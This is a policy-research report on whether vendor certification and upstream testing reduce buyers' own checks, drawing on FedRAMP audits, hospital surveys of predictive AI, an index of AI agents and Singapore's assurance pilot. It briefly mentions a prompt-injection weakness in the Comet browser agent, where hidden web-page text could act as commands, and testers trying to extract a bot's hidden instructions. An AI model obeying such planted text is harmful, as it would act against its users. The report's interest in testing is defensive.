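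In 2023, agencies were better at reading their own logs than at reading the supplier's reports. The Department of Agriculture supplied no evidence that it had reviewed those reports for any of its three systems. This does not fit the idea that agencies study the supplier's evidence and reduce their own checks accordingly. Some agencies may have trusted the original authorisation enough to see no need for later reports, and others may have lacked time or interest. In either case, they could have missed a problem that developed after the authorisation.

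Agencies usually knew which duties were theirs but did not always carry them out. In 2023 they had fully documented the division of duties for 14 of the 15 systems. The Treasury, however, did not require MFA for one of its software services, the same gap that exposed Snowflake's customers a year later.

The VA's answers in the 2026 audit come closest to treating a supplier's test as the agency's own. GAO found no plans or procedures for testing the response to a security incident on the VA's software service. VA officials replied that the vendor had run such a test in October 2025, but they supplied no evidence of it. They said they could not provide the vendor's documents because the vendor owned and ran the system. Even a thorough test by the vendor might not show whether VA staff knew whom to call or how to keep working without the system.

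The VA reviewed the supplier's monitoring reports for both systems, but it gave GAO no evidence that it had collected or read the audit logs that its own directive required it to collect. Officials said they were starting to move to a new monitoring system.

Transportation met every criterion for monitoring, incident response and service agreements on both its systems. An agency can therefore buy cloud services and still do all the work GAO expects of it. But GAO's draft had faulted Transportation for not documenting its use of tools to find flaws in one system, and GAO withdrew the finding only when the department sent the missing documents. The ratings depend on what agencies could document, so some of the other agencies' failures may also be due to poor record-keeping.

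Some gaps had causes unrelated to certification. State could not show that it had reviewed the supplier's reports for its platform service, and said that a reorganisation had moved the responsible teams. In 2023, some officials said that documenting their monitoring had seemed unnecessary, and others said that small customers had trouble changing a supplier's standard service agreement.

GAO also reported in 2023 that agencies had left FedRAMP's requirements out of their supplier contracts for several systems, although government policy tells them to include those requirements. Treasury officials thought this unnecessary because the services already had FedRAMP authorisation. Homeland Security and Labor officials considered the process and the authorisation sufficient to ensure compliance. These statements are evidence that a certificate led officials to leave out a safeguard, but the safeguard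 was a contract clause, and officials did not say that they had cancelled a test.

Neither audit compared these systems with uncertified ones, so neither shows how much monitoring the agencies would have done without FedRAMP.

### How GCC High won approval

A reused review is only as good as the original. FedRAMP had to deal with a doubtful review of Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a set of services, including email, for sensitive government data. In 2026, ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reconstructed how GCC High was approved, using internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

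The Justice Department approved GCC High in early 2020, after an assessor hired by Microsoft examined it and the department did its own evaluation. FedRAMP then began a review and asked for diagrams showing where the system encrypts data as it travels between servers. Its reviewers started with email and never got the detail they wanted. FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions.

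By then the product had spread. FedRAMP let agencies use a service during its review, and had listed GCC High as "in process" on its public marketplace. Other agencies took Justice's approval as a signal that the product met federal standards. Defence contractors bought it too. At a meeting that December, Microsoft's representative, John Bergin, argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of Justice and the outside assessor, and Justice's chief information officer supported him.

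A new FedRAMP director restarted the review of GCC High in 2024. The new team finished reviewing only two of the product's many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". It still recommended authorisation with conditions, partly because a refusal would affect the agencies already using the product. FedRAMP authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with a warning of unknown risks in the cover report.

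So Justice's approval had encouraged other agencies to use the product, and their use became a reason to approve it. A long list of users can make a product look better tested than it is. Suppose each agency's review has a 30 per cent chance of missing a serious fault. If six agencies review the product independently, the chance that all six miss the fault is less than one in a thousand. If one agency reviews it and the other five rely on that review, the chance is still 30 per cent. The real agencies presumably did some checking of their own, but each one that relied on Justice's approval added less assurance than an independent review would have.

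Microsoft disputes this account. In *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026), a Microsoft vice president, calls the reporting flawed and says GCC High passed an exhaustive technical review by agencies, accredited assessors and FedRAMP. Lorimer adds that authorisations normally include a plan for fixing remaining issues, that monitoring continues, and that agencies' chief information officers can read the full security package. Bergin told ProPublica that FedRAMP had set no standard for the diagrams. He also argued that if FedRAMP doubted the assessors it had approved, it should have raised that with them.

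A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that two assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted they could not get the information they needed from Microsoft. Coalfire declined to respond. Kratos, which took over the assessment, stands by its recommendation, denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft supplied all the required diagrams. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan, and Kratos disagreed with that decision.

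ProPublica does not report that anyone broke into GCC High through the gaps that worried the reviewers. The evidence shows how little they could establish about the product's security, which may be better than they could confirm.

The case also exposed a disagreement about who should judge security. Young's memo, from the previous administration, calls for FedRAMP to be an expert programme able to analyse and validate suppliers' claims. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, told ProPublica that the programme's job is to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves, not to determine whether a service is secure enough. But agencies often lack the staff for a thorough review. If they assume an authorisation means FedRAMP has judged a service secure, while FedRAMP leaves that judgement to them, neither may examine the service properly.

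### The case for shared reviews

Before FedRAMP, each agency vetted a cloud service separately, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently. Suppliers had to satisfy several sets of reviewers, and a lenient agency could approve a service that another would have refused. Repeating the work is also expensive. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) found that agencies and suppliers put the cost of pursuing an authorisation at tens of thousands to millions of dollars.

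GCC High also weakens the case for simply having agencies do more of their own testing. The Justice Department did its own evaluation and approved the product, while the central reviewers kept asking about encryption. They knew what to ask for because they had seen the diagrams that Amazon and Google routinely supplied. The central reviewers could identify missing evidence, but they were much worse at refusing a product that agencies already depended on. A rule against wide deployment before the review ended would have made refusal easier.

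Justice's own evaluation also left open whether Microsoft was following a rule specific to the department. The rule barred non-US citizens from helping to maintain its computer systems without a waiver, yet Microsoft used engineers based in China. A Justice employee told ProPublica that officials learned of this from the news outlet's reporting in 2025. The security plan Microsoft gave the department did not mention foreign engineers, though Microsoft says it had told Justice officials about them before 2020. Microsoft has since ended the practice in government systems. A shared review can easily miss a rule that applies to only one customer, so each customer has to check that its own rules are being followed.

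In a survey for GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), almost half of 24 agencies said FedRAMP had improved the security of their data. This is weak evidence against the idea that shared authorisation generally leaves customers worse off, because it records the agencies' opinions and more than half did not report the benefit. The same audit found that four agencies had not consistently completed key parts of the authorisation process, and officials blamed some of the gaps on unclear guidance. FedRAMP later rewrote its templates to make the division of duties clearer.

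In the 2019 survey, fifteen agencies also said they sometimes used services without FedRAMP authorisation, 247 services in total. Researchers could measure crowding out by comparing how closely each of these agencies monitored its authorised and unauthorised services. They would have to compare services that held similar data, since an agency might monitor an unauthorised service less simply because the service held nothing sensitive.

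## Hospitals: how often buyers check AI on their own patients

In 2023 and 2024, the American Hospital Association asked hospitals how many of their predictive AI models they had checked on their own patients. These models use a patient's record to estimate, for example, the chance that the patient will fall or be readmitted within a month. Hospitals usually get them from the company that supplies their electronic health record. More than 2,000 hospitals answered each year, far more buyers than GAO covered in its audits of a few agencies, but the answers are self-reported.

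### What a local evaluation involves

A local evaluation tests a model on the hospital's own patients. Suppose a hospital is considering a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The hospital can let the model score patients for a few months without showing staff the scores. It then uses the records to identify which patients developed sepsis, and counts how many of them the model flagged in time and how many patients without sepsis it also flagged. To check for bias, it repeats the count for different groups, such as men and women. After launch, it repeats the evaluation from time to time because patients and treatments change.

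Researchers usually summarise accuracy as the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would have an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1.

Even an accurate model can be much less useful in one hospital than in another. Suppose a model catches 60 per cent of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 12 per cent of other patients. If 64 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, the model flags about 38 of them and 112 others, so about one alarm in four is correct. If only 18 do, it flags about 11 of them and 118 others, so about one alarm in twelve is correct.

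### Epic's two sepsis models

Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of health records software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published an external validation (a test by people other than the developer) that found an AUROC of 0.63, which *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes as far below the advertised performance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results from external validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

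One possible reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the doctor may have learned little from a high score.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It no longer had this problem, and hospitals could adjust it using records of their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems.

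| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alarm setting that catches 60% of cases (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

Epic's own tests at three sites had given AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the vendor's figures were fairly close to what outsiders found. The old model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same four health systems, and the new one beat it at all four.

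But Michigan could not have worked out where to set its alarm from the vendor's figures, even if they had been accurate. If it had copied Emory's setting of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its sepsis cases, perhaps far fewer. A hospital also could not have used the AUROC to work out how many alarms to expect. Staff at the four systems would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alarms for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours.

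Wong and colleagues give several likely reasons for the differences between sites. The model seems better at spotting infections that patients arrive with than those they develop in hospital, which are harder to predict. Michigan and Oregon are specialist centres with more complicated patients. Hospitals also differ in how quickly they run blood tests. Epic advises against using the model's scores in a patient's first hour without a complete blood count. At Michigan, 30 per cent of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour, before a count was available, and the researchers left such patients out of the accuracy figures.

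All four systems adjusted the model to their own patients before switching it on, so the study cannot show how well it works as delivered. The alarms may also have made the model look more accurate than it was. An alarm can prompt staff to order a laboratory culture and antibiotics, and the researchers counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff had ordered both. But recorded sepsis rates did not change noticeably after launch, which suggests this effect was small.

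By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one despite four years of unfavourable published results. The study does not cover why they kept it, or whether they had checked it on their own patients and found that it worked well enough.

### How many hospitals check

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed the 2023 survey, in which 2,425 hospitals took part. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025) reports that 65 per cent of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent had checked the models for accuracy on local data and 44 per cent had checked them for bias.

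The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, or ONC, published its own analysis of the 2023 and 2024 surveys in September 2025. Among hospitals with predictive models, 79 per cent got at least some of them from their records vendor in 2023, and 80 per cent did in 2024. Many also used models from other companies or built their own.

The share of hospitals that check their models depends on how many models a hospital must check to be counted. In ONC's analysis, 80 per cent of hospitals with models had checked at least a few for accuracy in 2023, but only 63 per cent had checked most or all. Nong's 61 per cent is close to the stricter figure.

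| Share of hospitals with models that had checked | At least a few, 2023 | Most or all, 2023 | At least a few, 2024 | Most or all, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| Performance after launch | not asked | not asked | 79% | 58% |

In 2024, only about 3 per cent of hospitals said they had done no accuracy checks, and another 15 per cent did not know whether they had. The chief information officer typically filled in the survey, but only 41 per cent of hospitals made IT staff responsible for evaluating models. Some of those who did not know may have worked at hospitals where a clinical committee had done the checks.

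The survey could also overstate local checking. It let hospitals count evaluations that used data from their "hospital or health system", so a hospital in a large chain could answer yes if head office had tested the model at another site. Because the performance of Epic's model varied so much from place to place, such a test may be a poor guide to how well a model works on the hospital's own patients. Hospitals could also give the same answer whether they had run a six-month trial or spent an afternoon looking at a few records.

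### Buyers and builders

McDill reports that better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to check for accuracy and bias than hospitals that used outside developers' models. Hospitals that build models would probably check more even if no buyer relied on a vendor's tests, because they need data scientists who can also test a model, and they have to test their own to find out whether it works at all. The difference is therefore weak evidence that vendors' tests crowd out buyers' own.

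Buying a model from a vendor also differs from buying one with a third-party certificate. Epic's accuracy figures were its own claims about its product, and its second sepsis model had been out for more than three years before Wong and colleagues published the first external validation across several health systems. If buying a model leads hospitals to test less, that would show that they rely on suppliers. They might rely on an independent certificate more than on a supplier, or less, but the survey had no questions about certificates.

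ONC's published results show how checking varied by type of hospital and how many hospitals of each type used models from their records vendor. They do not compare the checking of bought models with that of home-built ones.

| Hospitals in 2024 | Used records vendor's models | Checked most or all models for accuracy | Checked most or all for bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 82% | 41% | 31% |
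| Part of a multi-hospital system | 79% | 76% | 62% |
| Customers of the leading records vendor | 90% | 80% | 64% |
| Customers of other records vendors | 59% | 52% | 45% |
| Government-owned | 86% | 53% | 43% |
| Non-profit | 89% | 72% | 55% |
| For-profit | 25% | 83% | 83% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 85% | 65% | 52% |
| 400 beds or more | 79% | 74% | 61% |

Relying on the records vendor was probably not the main reason some hospitals didn't check, because heavier use of vendors' models did not go with less checking. Independent hospitals used these models about as often as hospitals in larger systems but were much less likely to check. Customers of the leading vendor used its models more than other vendors' customers used theirs, and they also checked more.

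Expertise better explains the first gap, between hospitals in larger systems and independent ones. A hospital in a system can call on the system's analysts, while an independent one may have none. Among hospitals with models, 23 per cent of independents had built any of their own, compared with 55 per cent of those in systems. The gap in accuracy checks also widened between the two surveys, as the share of hospitals checking most or all of their models rose from 66 to 76 per cent in systems but fell from 44 to 41 per cent among independents.

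Hospital size matters less than system membership. In 2024, the largest hospitals were only 9 percentage points more likely than the smallest to check AI for accuracy, while the gap between system members and independent hospitals was 35 points. In 2023, hospitals of different sizes barely differed in how often they checked.

The effect of money is harder to separate from that of expertise, because a rich hospital can hire analysts. A lack of either could explain the low rates at government-owned hospitals and at critical access hospitals, which have fewer than 25 beds and are far from any other hospital. Fifty-nine per cent of critical access hospitals checked accuracy in both years.

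Contracts could also prevent checking, just as some AI developers' restrictions on benchmarking might. The survey did not cover contract terms. But Epic's contracts evidently did not stop researchers at four health systems from testing its model and publishing the results. Most of the leading vendor's customers also reported checking their models. Terms may be stricter elsewhere. A contract could also let a hospital test a model but not publish the results, which would leave other buyers uninformed without reducing the hospital's own testing.

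For-profit hospitals fit the crowding-out account better. They rarely used their records vendor's models and were the most likely to check AI on their own patients. But 79 per cent of them used models from other companies, so most were still buyers. They checked for accuracy and for bias at the same rate each year, 85 per cent in 2023 and 83 per cent in 2024. This suggests that a few chains may have answered for many hospitals, so the result may reflect only a handful of decisions.

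A shortage of expertise explains the survey results better than reliance on vendors does. The survey cannot rule out reliance, because a hospital with no analysts may also trust the vendor's reputation, and nobody knows how much it would have tested without that trust. Interviews with hospitals that considered a local evaluation and decided against it would reveal more.

Some useful checks need little expertise. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) recommends that hospitals record which alerts staff override and which outputs they reverse. It cites a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and clinicians then approved 22 of every 38 that it had not, raising the total to 84 per cent. A small hospital could keep the same kind of count, but it would also need to look for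 cases in which staff and software were both wrong.

### Generative AI from the same vendor

Hospitals also get generative AI tools through their records software, for example to draft notes or messages to patients. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the 2024 survey to see whether the first hospitals to adopt these tools were also the ones that checked their predictive models. Of 2,174 hospitals, 31.5 per cent already used these tools and another 24.7 per cent planned to within a year.

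The researchers counted how many of three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch) each hospital applied to most or all of its predictive models.

| Checks on predictive models | Share of hospitals with predictive models | Already used generative AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33% | 28% |
| One | 10% | 61% |
| Two | 11% | 55% |
| All three | 47% | 40% |

Hospitals that did all three checks were less likely to have started using generative AI than those that did only one. This remained true after the researchers adjusted for hospital size, ownership, location, finances, records vendor and other factors. Among hospitals that used generative AI or planned to within a year, those doing all three checks were about 12 percentage points less likely to be using it already. Everson and colleagues suggest that these hospitals are more cautious and want stronger evidence first.

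In the same comparison, hospitals that used predictive models from their records vendor were also about 22 percentage points more likely to be using generative AI already than those that got predictive models only from elsewhere. A hospital can easily switch on a tool that comes with software it already runs, even if no one has time to test it. Based on the table, nearly a quarter of the hospitals that used both predictive and generative AI applied none of the three checks to most of their predictive models.

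This is not evidence of crowding out, because the study covers only one year and did not measure how hospitals tested their generative tools. As with the thirty weaker insurers, average testing may fall just because less careful hospitals adopt AI. A certificate that reassured hesitant hospitals could lower the average in a similar way.

### The federal model-card rule

ONC also runs a certification programme for health records software. The programme is voluntary, but more than 96 per cent of American hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The HTI-1 rule added a requirement for what amounts to a model card. Developers had to comply by 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*.

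If certified software offered a predictive tool, its developer had to give users 31 pieces of information, which ONC called source attributes. They covered who built the tool and who paid for it, which patients it was for, what data it learned from, how well it performed and how the developer would maintain it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. But the rule set no minimum accuracy, so a hospital would have been wrong to assume that certification meant someone had approved the sepsis model.

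These requirements will end on 28 December 2026, when a new rule, HTI-5, takes effect. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and cutting back another to remove all its model-card requirements. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final version removed only 14 criteria but still dropped the model cards and the risk-management duties.

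According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal non-discrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic adds that many predictive tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. Most public comments opposed the change, and some argued that the cards' real readers were the committees that choose and supervise a hospital's software. Both sides may be right about who read the cards, since a doctor treating a patient has little use for a description of training data, but a committee planning a local evaluation can use it to decide which patients to test.

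The two surveys cannot show how the cards affected hospitals' testing. Hospitals answered the second survey between April and September 2024, so the rise in checking since 2023 came before developers had to comply with the requirement, though some developers may have prepared early. Even a later survey would have lacked a good comparison group, because almost every hospital uses certified software.

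The repeal offers a somewhat better opportunity to study the cards' effect. Once the cards disappear, hospitals should check more if the cards had crowded out local checks, and less if they had encouraged checks by giving committees a claim to test. But the duty to publish will end for all developers on the same day, some may keep publishing the information, and hospitals can still ask for it in their contracts. Hospitals may also test more or less for unrelated reasons, such as tighter budgets.

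Researchers could deal with some of this by comparing models within the same hospital. The duty fell on developers of certified software, so the repeal should leave a hospital's home-built models largely unaffected. For example, if a group of hospitals went from checking 60 per cent of their vendors' models before the repeal to 70 per cent afterwards, and from 80 to 82 per cent of their own, the extra 8-point rise for vendors' models would be some evidence that the cards had been crowding out checks. The survey would have to ask about checking separately for each source of model, which it did not do in 2023 or 2024.

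### Assurance labs and accreditation

Members of the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, have proposed a national network of independent assurance labs that would test medical AI on data from several hospitals. A lab's report would be closer to third-party certification than anything the hospital surveys asked about.

The study of Epic's second sepsis model suggests what such a lab could offer. A hospital would have learned from a report with the same findings that the new model was better than the old one, that it did less well at specialist centres, and that its early scores depended on prompt blood tests. The hospital could safely rely on the comparison, since the new model did better at all four systems. The hospital would still have to choose its own alarm setting and find out how many false alarms its nurses would face.

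In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued voluntary guidance recommending that hospitals ask vendors how they tested a tool, check that it suits their own patients and monitor it after launch. If an accreditor made these checks a condition of accreditation, hospitals would have to test locally to be accredited, so accreditation could hardly replace local testing. But the requirement would be hardest for independent hospitals to meet, because most of them do not yet check most of their models. They might respond by buying less AI, or by producing paperwork that satisfies inspectors without testing properly.

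An assurance lab could help these hospitals more by evaluating the model on their own patients' records. The hospitals would then be paying a specialist to do their local testing, much as a firm without a security team hires penetration testers. They would still need someone on staff to act on the results and to notice when the model or the patients had changed enough to test again.

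## What companies building on general-purpose models test

HubSpot, an American company that sells marketing and sales software, lets its customers fill in templates to set up AI agents that run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot deploys those models, and each customer is also a deployer because it gives the agent its own instructions and data. OpenAI, HubSpot or the customer could test the finished agent, and each has some reason to think that another already has.

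### What the makers of agents publish

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what the public could learn at the end of 2025 about 30 widely used agents, including HubSpot's. They drew on companies' websites, manuals and papers and gave each company four weeks to correct its entry, but ran no tests themselves.

Nearly all the agents relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. This strengthens the case for shared evaluations, since good tests of these three model families would help almost every company in the sample. But most companies published very little about the safety of their own agents.

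| Public information about the agent | Agents, out of 30 |
| --- | --- |
| A security or compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001 | 25 |
| A general AI safety framework | 15 |
| Results on tests of ability | 9 |
| Results of the company's own safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |

Every agent in the last two rows came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which also make the underlying models. No company that built on someone else's model had published a system card for its agent or documented an outside safety test. Crowding out could produce this pattern if companies that buy a model leave safety testing to its maker. But the pattern could also arise because the three model makers have large safety teams and face more public scrutiny than a company that sells marketing software. The comparison between hospitals that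 build their own models and hospitals that buy them has the same weakness.

The first row shows that business customers get security checks instead. HubSpot has a SOC 2 report, and the security firm Packetlabs has done a penetration test, but HubSpot publishes neither the test's method nor its results. It leaves safeguards for a particular agent largely to the customer. A customer that read the SOC 2 report would learn how HubSpot protects data, but not whether the customer's own agent might quote a client the wrong price. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone may give buyers false assurance, though they did not study how buyers use them.

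### Undisclosed tests and absent tests

A company may test its agent thoroughly and publish nothing. Staufer and colleagues therefore distinguish "None found", meaning they found no public information, from "None", meaning they confirmed there was nothing to find. Companies had published results from internal safety tests for five of the 30 agents, but the number tested internally could be anywhere from five to 30.

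The companies had a chance to point out tests that the researchers had missed. About a quarter replied in some form, but only four offered substantive comments. We might expect a company with good results to mention them, so the silence is slight evidence that some had no good results to report. But a company might also have ignored the email, or preferred not to tell attackers which weaknesses it had looked for.

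It can be hard to tell from public information what a company has tested. Perplexity, which makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, has published research on defending against prompt injection, so its staff have presumably tried such attacks. But it has not published a safety evaluation of Comet. In 2025, outside researchers found several ways to attack the browser, including web pages with hidden text that Comet could treat as commands. The public record doesn't show whether Perplexity missed these weaknesses in its tests, found them but had not yet fixed them, or never looked for them.

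A survey could ask companies directly, as the American Hospital Association asked hospitals. Staufer and colleagues cite a survey of 1,993 companies by the consulting firm McKinsey in June and July 2025, in which 62 per cent of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it has an interest in the subject. The figure covers the use of agents and does not show how many of those organisations red-team an agent before launch or monitor it afterwards.

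A survey about testing would need separate questions about the model and the finished product, because an insurer that had run a public benchmark on GPT and one that had tried doctored invoices on its own assistant could both truthfully say that they test their AI. The survey should also cover when the company last tested and what it changed as a result. To address crowding out directly, it would need to cover whether the company had ever dropped a planned test because a supplier had done something similar.

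### Another team's job

Some companies may do little testing because nobody in them thinks it is their job. Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, and the engineers often regarded questions of responsible AI as outside their power, ability or responsibility. Engineers build modern software from parts that other people make, which encourages this view. Widder explains in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that engineers may not know how others collected the data they use, or what customers will do with the product.

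The likely result, described in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), is that people take responsibility for the parts they directly control and may ignore harm that arises elsewhere. At the home insurer, the engineer who connects the assistant to the claims records might consider offensive replies the model provider's problem and wrong payments the claims department's. The claims department might assume the engineer has tested the payments.

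An engineer who thinks this way would not test more if the provider withdrew its system card. A certificate could still make matters worse by giving the engineer something to show a colleague who asks about safety. The interviews are not enough to tell which of these possibilities is right, and they took place before the release of ChatGPT, when far fewer companies were building on general-purpose models.

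Even a company that accepts responsibility may not know what to test. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a firm may be unaware of risks that its suppliers have created:

- A supplier knows about the risk but keeps it confidential. For example, it may know that its model handles long documents badly.
- The supplier doesn't know either.
- The risk comes from a combination of parts and appears only in use. A model that summarises accurately and a payment tool that works perfectly can still pay the wrong person if the summary leaves out a name.

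Better upstream assurance would help with the first of these. If an auditor published the weakness, the insurer would know to test long policies, so the audit would crowd in the insurer's own testing. For the third, somebody has to test the parts together.

### Singapore's testing pilot

In February 2025, Singapore's communications regulator, IMDA, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began a trial of that kind of testing with 17 deployers and 16 specialist testing firms. Some participants chose their own partners, and the foundation matched others.

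AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a pilot covering 17 applications. Each application had to use a language model or a similar system, and had to be in use or intended for use. The tester had to come from outside the organisations that built or deployed the application, and had to test the application itself, not just the underlying model. Sixteen of the applications were already live, though seven of those had only a limited group of users.

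Each deployer began by choosing the risks that mattered most to it. The top concern was inaccurate or incomplete answers, followed by breaches of industry rules and by unsafe content. Testers mostly had to create their own tests for each application, and seldom used ready-made benchmarks except to look for unsafe content in applications open to the public.

| Application | What the deployer worried about | How the testers approached it |
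| --- | --- | --- |
| Changi General Hospital's summaries of medical reports | Wrong facts, or wrong advice on a patient's follow-up | Compared the summaries with a doctor's reading of the same reports |
| Changi Airport's chatbot | Harmful or invented answers, and refusals of reasonable questions | Simulated many kinds of traveller and made thousands of hostile attempts |
| Fourtitude's customer service chatbot | Offence to religious, cultural or racial groups in Malaysia | Wrote hostile prompts for that setting |
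| A manufacturer's internal question-answering bot | Leaks of confidential designs | Tried to extract secrets and the bot's hidden instructions |
| MIND Interview's screening of job candidates | Unfair bias | Compared the tool's results by sex, by race and by both together |

The hospital's tester, SoftServe, also examined the steps inside the application. It checked the facts the model had extracted from each report, then worked out what follow-up those facts implied under the medical guideline. If the final advice was wrong, staff could see whether the model had misread the report or misapplied the guideline. A single quality score could have hidden the mistake. A summary that gets 19 of 20 facts right scores 95 per cent, but if the missing fact is the number of growths in a patient's bowel, the hospital may call the patient back too late.

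Many of the tests took the deployer and tester a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. Finding suitable test cases was harder, and 13 of the 17 pairs had trouble with it. Verify AI, which tested an insurer's public chatbot on road safety, had a language model write questions from the document the chatbot used for its answers. The home insurer could do the same with its policies, as long as claims staff checked the answers.

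Most testers used a few hundred cases, which is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. With 300 independent cases, a tester has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that affects one answer in 100, but only a 26 per cent chance of seeing one that affects one in 1,000. Catching a fault that affects one in 10,000 with 99.99 per cent confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. The figure given in an essay in the AI Verify Foundation report, by a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, is about 10,000, but that many prompts would reveal such a fault only about 63 per cent of the time. A deployer with a busy chatbot would probably find many of its rarest faults by monitoring real conversations.

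The organisers did not ask to see the test results, so their report describes how the firms tested but not how many faults they found, and it cannot show how often a well-rated model led to a poor application. Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* describes case studies, some connected with the pilot, in which a method from the testing firm Resaro identified specific improvements that systems needed before use and that vendors' benchmarks had not revealed. Resaro sells such tests, but the finding is plausible because no general benchmark contains a particular hospital's reports.

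### Did the pilot lead deployers to test more?

The pilot is only indirect evidence of crowding in, because the deployers were responding to a government body's offer to introduce them to testers, not to a certificate or a published evaluation. They had also volunteered, so they were probably more interested in testing than most companies. The report does not measure how much testing they did before they joined or after the pilot ended.

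Some of the pilot's participants returned for its successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The sandbox began on 7 July 2025, according to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Techgoondu's *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, prompt injections* (2025) reported that it would cover agents and pay more attention to data leaks and prompt injection. By May 2026, it had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026*. The latest group of 13 included Changi General Hospital, Fourtitude and the technology company NCS, all of which had taken part in the pilot. The hospital and NCS brought different applications, and all three had new testers. They evidently thought another round was worth the effort, though good publicity may have been part of the reason.

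According to the AI Verify Foundation, participants in the Sandbox choose a tester after commercial discussions, finish within three months and publish a case study. Taking part does not bring regulatory approval, so it is harder to present a test as official permission to stop testing. But deployers can still choose a lenient tester, just as sellers can choose a lenient SOC 2 auditor.

In May 2026, Singapore announced a programme to accredit AI testing firms. If it works, a company with no AI specialists could use the accreditation to find a competent firm to test its application. This kind of certificate could increase deployers' testing, because it would help them choose a tester without certifying that their product was safe.

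Outside testing could also have the opposite effect further down the chain. The makers of at least five of the pilot's applications intended to supply them to other businesses. Tookitaki, for example, makes an assistant that helps investigate money laundering. The outside test examined Tookitaki's own application, but it is upstream assurance for a bank that buys the assistant, and the bank might treat it as a reason not to test the assistant on its own transactions.

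### What assurance sellers hear from buyers

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, draws on interviews with 15 people who audit or evaluate AI, set standards, or train others to do so. One, who evaluates models, said the main purpose of evaluating them was to "reassure companies" so they could adopt AI with more confidence. Another, at a multinational consulting firm, had asked a supplier to go through a demanding certification, after which the supplier could also do business with many of the firm's competitors.

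That is the saving supporters of certification hope for. The interview does not show whether the consulting firm or its competitors then tested the supplier's product less, or whether they would have tested it at all.

The interviewees were less confident about the certificates themselves. Many thought ISO/IEC 42001 focused too much on whether a procedure exists and too little on how well it works. An auditor said that a company could comply with some requirements by doing very little or an enormous amount. A home insurer comparing two certified providers would therefore not know which had done more.

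Groves and colleagues also cite a British survey in which 53 per cent of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they go on sale. If purchasing staff share this belief, crowding out is harder to measure. A buyer who thinks every AI product has passed an official test may do little testing even when the product has no certificate. Researchers who compared buyers of certified and uncertified products would then find no difference in testing, although both groups were relying on certificates they believed their products had.

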